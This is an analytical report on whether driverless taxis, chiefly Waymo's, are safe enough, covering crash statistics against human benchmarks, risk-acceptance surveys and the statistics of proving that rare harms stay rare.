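On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that the car braked hard as soon as the child began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

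If the model is right, the car reacted better than a person would have, and the child was probably hurt less as a result. But the comparison starts with the car already going 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, because there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

Had the Waymo been travelling 1 mph slower, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it almost exactly where the child was. When a car brakes with constant force, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is just under 16, so a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped completely over that distance.

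To stop in time, a human would have had to drive more slowly than the taxi, because people react later. In Waymo's scenario, the human slows only from 17 to 14 mph, so the square of the speed falls by 93. The later reaction therefore uses up almost two-thirds of the distance over which the taxi was braking. With the same delay, the human would have had to be driving at about 12 mph to stop in time. These results rest on rounded speeds and assume that both drivers brake equally hard. The disagreement is about how fast a careful driver would have been going, since at 17 mph they would have hit the child harder than the taxi did, but at 12 mph they would probably have missed.

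Twelve mph seems a fair speed to expect of a careful driver passing double-parked cars at drop-off time. The road-safety experts who worked with Rizzi wanted a far lower speed of 3 to 4 mph wherever a pedestrian might step out unseen. Waymo's counterfactual is good evidence about the car's reactions, but it doesn't show whether the car should have been going that fast.

Within a week of the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own. Opening these investigations does not mean that either agency found the car at fault.

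### Absence of unreasonable risk, and how Waymo applies it

The test in automotive standards is the absence of unreasonable risk, with no numerical limit. Junietz and colleagues give the definition of an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Developers must therefore respect a limit that society has not stated.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe how Waymo, their employer, applies this definition. The company reviews twelve criteria before deciding whether to release a new version of its driving system.

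| Criterion | What the company reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, each against a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive human |
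| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, against target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause grave injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
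| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks rated above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending rides |

The specialists responsible for each method recommend its targets, a committee of senior staff reviews them, and a safety board approves them before the evaluation starts. The board then judges the twelve results together without adding them into one figure, because Favarò and colleagues consider a complete numerical total of the risks not yet achievable. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's total mileage or a gradual start in a city with heavier rain.

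This is a much broader test than a crash rate, and it can catch a dangerous bug before anyone is hurt. Fixing the targets in advance also makes it harder to excuse a bad result. But the paper publishes no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues leave minimum benchmarks for industry and regulators to agree on, and refer readers to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some of its own. The twelve criteria describe a careful process, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether Waymo requires its cars to be 10% safer than human drivers or ten times safer. Waymo also sets the targets itself and decides whether it has met them.

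### What people accept, and what is acceptable

A survey can try to measure which risks people accept, but calling a risk acceptable is a judgement that it is justified. Americans accept the risk of ordinary driving every day, but that does not justify 40,000 deaths a year. Conversely, Junietz and colleagues warn that a fatal crash in the first days of a service could turn the public against a system that meets every reasonable limit.

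People accept much higher risks when they choose them. In the older research that Junietz and colleagues review, people accepted a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 100 for activities they chose, such as dangerous sports, but only about 1 in 100,000 at work and 1 in a million when others imposed the risk. Robotaxi passengers are closer to people who choose a risk, and nearby pedestrians are closer to people who have one imposed on them. High ridership is therefore evidence that passengers accept the risk, but not that pedestrians do.

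For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, asking each person about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. By Goodall's conversion of the results, half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about self-driving vehicles would accept only 0.028, so self-driving vehicles would have to be about seven times as safe. Liu and colleagues concluded that a self-driving car is tolerable if it is four to five times as safe as the average human driver, and broadly acceptable if it is a hundred times as safe.

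Those numbers are less reliable than they appear. Goodall found that the survey's instructions gave a human death rate only about a quarter of the actual US rate. Respondents who take that figure as normal will naturally name a lower one for machines. The seven-to-one ratio is more reliable than either number because both groups received the same instructions.

Nees (2019) avoided tiny probabilities by asking 504 online participants where a self-driving car should rank among human drivers. The typical participant placed themselves at the 74th percentile for safety and wanted the car to be about 9 points higher. These answers are hard to turn into a risk limit. Four out of five participants thought they were safer than the median driver, so many of them were wrong, and it is unclear whether they wanted a car that drives better than they do or better than they think they do. A high enough percentile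 is also impossible to meet, because many people never crash and a car at the 99th percentile might therefore never be allowed to crash.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reported three preregistered studies of the same problem and traced people's extreme demands partly to this overconfidence and partly to a general distrust of algorithms. If that is right, people could still refuse driverless cars that met every demand for safety. Trust remains low in newer surveys. In early 2025, 13% of US drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them. This figure measures only trust and does not show what crash rate would change drivers' minds.

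In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people who had lost relatives in crashes or seen them seriously injured, published a framework for what the public ought to accept from automated vehicles. *Safety First, Always* sets out a "Gain & Guard Rule". Under this rule, before full commercial service, a system must cut deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human driving, averaged over all the conditions in which it may operate. It must also be no worse than human drivers in any one set of conditions. Systems that fall short could still run in supervised pilots, with twofold and fourfold improvements as example thresholds. Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, writes in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that the group wants a hundredfold improvement in the long term.

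For the traveller with 3,000 miles a year, a tenfold cut in risk means 3.3 deaths per million such travellers a year, close to the limit from minimum endogenous mortality. Conner argues for a tenfold cut by analogy with commercial aviation, which he says is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile because regulators insisted on preventing crashes. The comparison shows that a society can demand far more safety than it demands of drivers, but it is less useful for choosing a number because airliners fly well apart from each other and away from pedestrians.

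The "no worse anywhere" half guards against a fleet that does well on average while endangering people in one district or at one time of day. Miller, who contributed to the framework and supports it, admits that regulators could not use deaths to check it, because deaths are too rare within any one set of conditions and a single fatal crash could be bad luck. He would instead judge each set of conditions by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations.

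Changing Lanes also defends the tenfold requirement as realistic, because Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The first figure is a 17-fold improvement, but the second is less than sixfold. The rule covers injuries as well as deaths, so Waymo would not yet meet it.

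## How often are people injured in crashes with driverless taxis?

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough about its miles and crashes for outsiders to check its injury rate. Its latest figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles driven with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers, adjusted to the same area and roads, was 3.77. For serious-injury crashes, the rate was 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

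Waymo announced these results on September 24, 2026, and they were still its newest in late November. The company mostly gives rates and percentages, but readers can calculate the counts. Multiplying the injury rates by 271.3 gives about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. The serious-injury rate is rounded too coarsely for this method, but Waymo also reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so about 3 happened.

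| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 79 | 436 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Waymo calculates its intervals with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent events that happen at a steady rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. A fleet with the highest rate in that range would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer crashes, and one with the lowest rate would have a 2.5% chance of three or more. If the benchmark is right, Waymo's cars have between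 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The invented fleet's looser limit of 0.05 is above the whole interval, but the stricter limit of 0.01 is inside it, so nobody can yet tell whether Waymo would meet the stricter one.

Waymo's fleet has an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, so it fails a "no injury" threshold. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, which at this rate means nearly three injury crashes a week. These figures include every injury crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it.

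### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo identifies its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under the agency's Standing General Order, in force since 2021. It counts an injury crash whenever the report lists an alleged injury to anyone, inside or outside the taxi. To identify serious-injury crashes, it requests the police report and checks for K or A, the two most severe codes on the KABCO injury scale. If the police report doesn't arrive before publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown" in that category.

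The company calculates the crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but would look twice as dangerous if the human rate were based on crashes.

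Waymo then removes freeways from the human data, because its results cover only surface streets. This is fair, since people crash less often per mile on freeways, so including them would have lowered the benchmark. But the figures therefore provide no evidence about the freeway driving that California stopped in November.

Waymo then corrects the human injury rate for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, which means 100 crashes for every 68 in the records, so Waymo multiplies the rate by 1.47. The estimate is national, and Waymo concedes that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6, but the reduction would still be 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers a little.

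Finally, Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its taxis drive. For example, if people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and the taxis drive 80% of their miles downtown, the benchmark is 5.2. The city's average could still be only 3, because people do most of their driving in the suburbs.

The weighting does not account for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. In a separate study, Waymo found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash during the same hours.

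### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, and cases in which a person was driving. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of the incidents to the police. This method avoids having to estimate how many crashes people fail to report, but it depends on the researchers' judgement and on the companies' own descriptions.

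Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the crashes that passed the test, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, and their injury crash rate was 81% below. Waymo found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but its rates for both groups were much higher. Teoh and colleagues estimated 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo's cars, while Waymo estimated 3.77 and 0.67.

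The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the institute used the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where the taxis drive. Waymo's approach is more appropriate for a fleet that works mainly in dense districts, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

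Waymo's higher figure for injury crashes involving its own cars in San Francisco (0.67) is still 47% below the institute's lower figure for people (1.27), even though Waymo's figure includes slight injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes therefore looks secure, but the exact size of the reduction is much less certain.

The institute's other results for individual cities vary more. For crashes of all severities, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may partly explain the San Francisco figure. That is plausible, because the reduction there is much larger when only injury crashes are counted, at about 76%.

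The study was too small to show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than expected. They had three such crashes that a person would probably have reported, which is slightly more than expected, but the interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many. Waymo's newer figures are more informative because they cover five times the distance.

### Where the improvement is smaller

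Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. They do much less well in front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, almost half of all its injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, a 48% reduction. For all other types of crash combined, the reduction is about 89%.

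Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the sample was too small to rule out no difference in that rate. This is roughly what one would expect, because software that doesn't get distracted can avoid almost all crashes into the car in front but has little control over the driver behind. A taxi can still make being hit from behind more likely by braking sharply for no good reason. The figures don't separate crashes that involved such braking from those in which the driver behind failed to stop at a red light.

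Secondary crashes, in which a vehicle is caught up in a collision that began between others, show a similar pattern. Waymo had 23 with injuries, 59% fewer than the 55 expected.

Other studies of fault had similar results. Teoh and colleagues judged the taxi to be the main contributor in five of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in another five. The developers' site SegmentFault lists 38 Waymo crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 that involved an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Only one was clearly Waymo's fault, and 34 seemed to be mostly or entirely the fault of others. These judgements are less certain than the crash counts, because most of the detail comes from Waymo's own account of each crash.

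### Deaths in crashes that involved a Waymo

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In each case, another vehicle set off the crash or struck the person who died.

The first death in a crash involving a driverless taxi was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. A Waymo had stopped at a red light when a car hit it from behind at high speed, according to SegmentFault. The six-car pileup killed one person and injured five.

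In Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. According to Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the taxi was slowing with its turn signal on to let a pedestrian cross the entrance to a parking lot. The motorcyclist fell into the next lane, where another car hit them less than a second later. Boing Boing (2025) cites local reports that the driver of that car fled. The taxi's slowing was one of the events that led to the crash, but a careful driver would also have slowed for the pedestrian.

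The third death was in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw them into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). Police said the Waymo was in the opposite lane (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car*).

Two of these deaths fall within the period of Waymo's figures, so the crashes that caused them should be among its three serious crashes. The percentages for individual cities imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. The Dallas death came later, and Dallas is not one of the five areas in the comparison. Waymo leaves out both the miles and the crashes of cities where it has driven too little for a comparison, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

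### Serious crashes missing from the total

The count of three may already be too low. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a June 2026 crash in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, also in the Phoenix area. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. If the one serious crash Waymo counted in that area is the Tempe death, it has not counted this one. The police may have graded the injury as less than incapacitating, or their report may not have arrived in time. Adding this crash would change the reduction from 95% to 93%.

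More serious crashes have followed since June. Besides the death in Dallas, there were at least four:

- On July 26 in Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and struck a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously hurt, and two Waymo riders also reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.
- In September, also in Los Angeles, an SUV crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo that was slowing down. The Machine Record gives the SUV driver's injuries as serious.
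- In October in Atlanta, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. Two of the car's passengers reported serious injuries, according to The Machine Record.
- On November 16 in Phoenix, an oncoming vehicle hit one of two stopped Waymos at speed. One person had life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

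There were five such crashes in about 20 weeks, compared with three in all the years before. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 80 million miles in that time, so the rate would be about 0.06 per million miles. That is more than five times the published rate but less than a third of the human benchmark. The comparison is rough, because the federal forms record alleged injuries and the police may grade some of them lower. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 95% as settled until Waymo publishes the figures for the second half of 2026.

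### Disputes over the benchmark

One objection to this evidence is that Waymo's own staff chose the method and did the analysis. Waymo replies that its researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data. The latest paper it lists covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total, so reviewers have examined the method but not the latest results. False crash reports would also expose Waymo to action by NHTSA. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check, and even the institute's study relied on Waymo's mileage figures.

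The institute's support is therefore valuable but not fully independent. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising Waymo's openness. IIHS president David Harkey was more cautious about the result. In the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and criticised the federal data.

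A second dispute is about the age of the cars, since Waymo's taxis are fairly new and the human benchmark includes old cars without automatic braking. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. That implies the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, so age explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. An earlier Swiss Re study found no injury claims against Waymo over 3.8 million miles, but that distance was too short to show much.

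The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says it can't produce a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Goodall estimates that "model" drivers have about a third fewer crashes. Using that estimate as a rough adjustment would lower the injury benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.5, and Waymo's cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. Impaired drivers cause a larger share of the worst crashes, so the adjustment should be bigger for those crashes. But even if it removed half of the 58 expected serious crashes, 29 would remain, compared with Waymo's three.

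Empty taxis are a harder problem, because a crash is less likely to injure someone when nobody is in the taxi. In the institute's study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty. Only 19% of those crashes involved an injury, compared with 45% when somebody was aboard. If the two rates had been equally high, there would have been nearly 40% more injury crashes. The same adjustment to Waymo's current figures would cut the reduction from 82% to about 75%. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the taxi, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have also fallen by 82%. This is a strong reply, because it shows that the cars have fewer severe collisions and not just fewer people to injure.

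In its September announcement, Waymo described 841 fewer injury crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. That is true only if human drivers would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles. When someone takes a robotaxi instead of their own car, it replaces the miles of the trip but adds empty miles before and after it. If half of the miles are empty, which is close to what California's records show, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the benchmark. The original comparison is fairer when robotaxis are compared with human-driven taxis, which also drive empty miles.

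The transport writer David Zipper argued in January 2026 that robotaxis had driven too few miles to judge their effect on fatal crashes. Waymo agrees that its miles are too few for a separate comparison of deaths, so the 95% is evidence about serious injuries and deaths together and cannot show that the cars kill fewer people. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and none of Waymo's five areas has much snow.

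### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

This evidence doesn't automatically apply to other companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, used the same general approach as Waymo on some of the same streets. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a person to report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. This suggests that the two fleets' crashes differed, but it doesn't prove that Cruise crashed more often per mile, because Cruise published no usable mileage.

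The institute's study found 53 Zoox crashes on public roads up to the end of 2024, ten of them serious enough to report. None of those ten happened in driverless operation, so they are poor evidence about the service Zoox runs today. Mileage is missing for Zoox too, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every operator to report its miles by month and place, separating supervised from driverless miles.

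That separation matters most for Tesla, which has not made clear how many of its 10 million "autonomous" miles had a supervisor aboard. At the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a 12% chance of having none, so a record without one would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Over the 1 million miles that Tesla had called unsupervised by September, the chance of having none would be 81%.

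Minor injuries are common enough to be more useful for judging safety. Human drivers would have nearly four injury crashes in 1 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have only a 2% chance of having none over that distance. Tesla could therefore already provide some evidence about minor injuries if it published which crashes happened during its unsupervised miles and where it drove those miles.

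Baidu's Apollo Go may well have driven enough for a proper comparison with human drivers. But it operates in China, where the American reporting order does not apply, and its ride totals do not show how many people were injured. To make the comparison, an outsider would need its driverless miles, a list of crashes that includes minor ones, and police data for the same streets.

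## Can anyone show that rare and unforeseen events will stay rare?

Waymo's record shows that injuries have been rare so far. The third premise of the argument also requires the operator to show in advance that its taxis will stay below the threshold, which covers events that nobody has seen yet. The rarer the harm, the more driving this takes. A large company can collect enough evidence about minor injuries in months, but for deaths it needs at least hundreds of millions of miles. No amount of driving can show how harmful the next new kind of event will be.

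### What a clean record proves

If a fleet causes some kind of harm at a constant rate of r events per mile, and the events are independent, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance is 5% when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So after n miles without an event, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The true rate could be higher, but then the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving those miles without an event.

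Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a company would need about 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that its cars do better. For serious-injury crashes, at 0.21 per million miles, it would need 14 million. A big company could drive that far before opening to the public. But if test drivers were aboard, it would also have to work out what the car would have done each time a driver intervened.

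Deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) had reported a similar figure of 300 million miles without a fatal crash, for 99% confidence. In 2021, *Certified Control* could still contrast the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo had driven.

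Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in early July 2026. But it drove those miles in public service, so the public took the risk before the evidence was available.

The test is also hard for a safe fleet to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths per 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

### After the first fatal crash

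Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they reached 275 million miles, and a third followed in August. The 3/n rule requires a record with no fatal crashes, so it no longer applies, and each death increases the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Observed rate at that point, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | – |
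| 1 | 435 million | 21% |
| 3 | 711 million | 39% |
| 10 | 1.56 billion | 59% |

These figures come from the same Poisson model, with 95% confidence. By early December 2026 Waymo had probably driven around 360 million miles, or somewhat more, since its published total leaves out newer cities. Three deaths over that distance give a rate of 0.83 per 100 million miles, about a quarter below the human rate. The 90% interval runs from 0.23 to 2.2, so Waymo's true rate could be a fifth of the human rate or twice as high. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 711 million miles in about 20 months. That distance would be enough to show a rate below the human one only if nobody else died in a crash with one of its cars, and at the present rate about three more people would die in that time.

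This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts deaths and not the vehicles involved. Goodall counts vehicles, and found one in a fatal crash per 65 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in five or six fatal crashes over 360 million miles, compared with Waymo's three. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer about one time in five. Goodall's data are from 2009 and cover the whole country, including freeways, so this is only a rough check. Either way, nobody can yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

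If the company must also show a margin of improvement, it must drive much farther. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the fleet is only 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles. Random variation in the number of deaths easily hides a small difference, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the distance required.

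A large safety improvement is easier to detect than a small one, but proving that it meets a strict limit is still hard. The tenfold cut that Families for Safe Streets wants would lower the limit to 0.109 deaths per 100 million miles. Proving that a fleet meets it would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. A fleet that only just met the limit would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of passing, so the cars would have to be far safer than required to have a good chance.

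Kalra and Paddock's waiting times depend on their assumption of 100 test cars. In 2025, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why the fleet should be so small. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20% would take 14 years instead of 400. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 taxis drives much longer hours and would need less than two years. But the precision comes from counting deaths. If the taxis turned out to be no safer than human drivers, about 96 people would die before the company had measured the rate this precisely.

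By contrast, the calculation is favourable for injuries. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo's reduction is much larger than 20%.

### What aviation engineers had already found

The problem is older than driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

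A taxi's target is less extreme. At 25 mph, the human death rate is one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliability" as fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, so a taxi as safe as a human driver falls just short of it, and one ten times safer is well within it. Taxi companies also have thousands of cars on the road, far more vehicles than aircraft makers of the time could have expected to use in a test.

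Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate the curve. In one experimental program, six fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

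Testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give an example from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults appeared only once in some 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a fault can also introduce a new one, which may be worse.

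Their best-known result is that if software has run for a time t without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it an even chance of running for another t without failing. More generally, the chance of it surviving a further time s is t/(t + s). A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would therefore have an even chance of driving another 275 million without one, and about a 5% chance of driving another 5 billion, which the large invented fleet drives in a year.

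Engineers still disagree about how relevant these calculations are. In the same mailing-list thread, Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, regretted that the RAND study cites neither of the 1993 papers, but did not think its questions or mathematics were dated. He is right about the mathematics, but the fleet size the study assumed is out of date, and so is its conclusion that the required miles could not practically be driven.

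### Adding prior evidence to the miles

Before its taxis start driving, a company already has some evidence about their safety. It has tested the software, checked the design and perhaps added a simple backup system that stops the car. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems, then updates these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on what they assume.

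Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

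With no deaths on record, the worst case is an assessor who puts 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer than a human and the other 10% on one barely worse than a human. The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and after 69 million miles they have slightly more than doubled, enough to reach that threshold. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence in the safer car would need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

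The method can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but the reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who was already 95% sure would need no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior belief on how many similar systems with similar checks turned out to be as safe as hoped. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this: if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight earlier driving systems, all known to be 100 times safer than people. No system is known to be that safe, and showing it for even one would take tens of billions of miles of driving.

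A single death also weakens the case for safety more here than in the classical calculation. A car 100 times safer than a human driver would have only a 3% chance of a death in 275 million miles, so when one happens, the assessor has to doubt that the car is that safe, and the method required less driving only because of that belief. For a taxi, the belief was implausible from the start, at least if the count includes crashes that others cause, such as the San Francisco pileup.

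### When the old miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that the whole fleet drives the same way and that neither its software nor its surroundings change. Koopman (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every change in the surroundings and every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, could invalidate the earlier driving experience.

If each update really reset the count, nobody could show much about any version. Waymo's fleet would drive about 4 million miles on a version that lasts a week. Human drivers would have 15 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars normally have two or three, so a week is enough to notice if ordinary injury crashes become much more common. But human drivers would have fewer than one serious-injury crash over the same distance, so a version as dangerous as they are would have a 43% chance of going the week without one.

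Resetting the mileage count after every software change is too strict, because most of the software usually stays the same and the company tests each change. Waymo's 271 million miles came from many versions, so they are good evidence of how well its staff have screened releases so far, but weaker evidence about the next release, particularly if it contains a large change. A repair can fail to solve the problem, as happened with the freeway construction zones and may have happened with Waymo's recall over school buses.

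Zhao and colleagues calculate how much old mileage counts after a change. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 90% believer. If the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse, B still needs 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B needs 170 million, more than A did. B can need more miles despite the extra evidence because the assessor started with a strong belief about A itself, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Old miles therefore greatly reduce the driving needed only when the company is nearly certain that the change did no harm.

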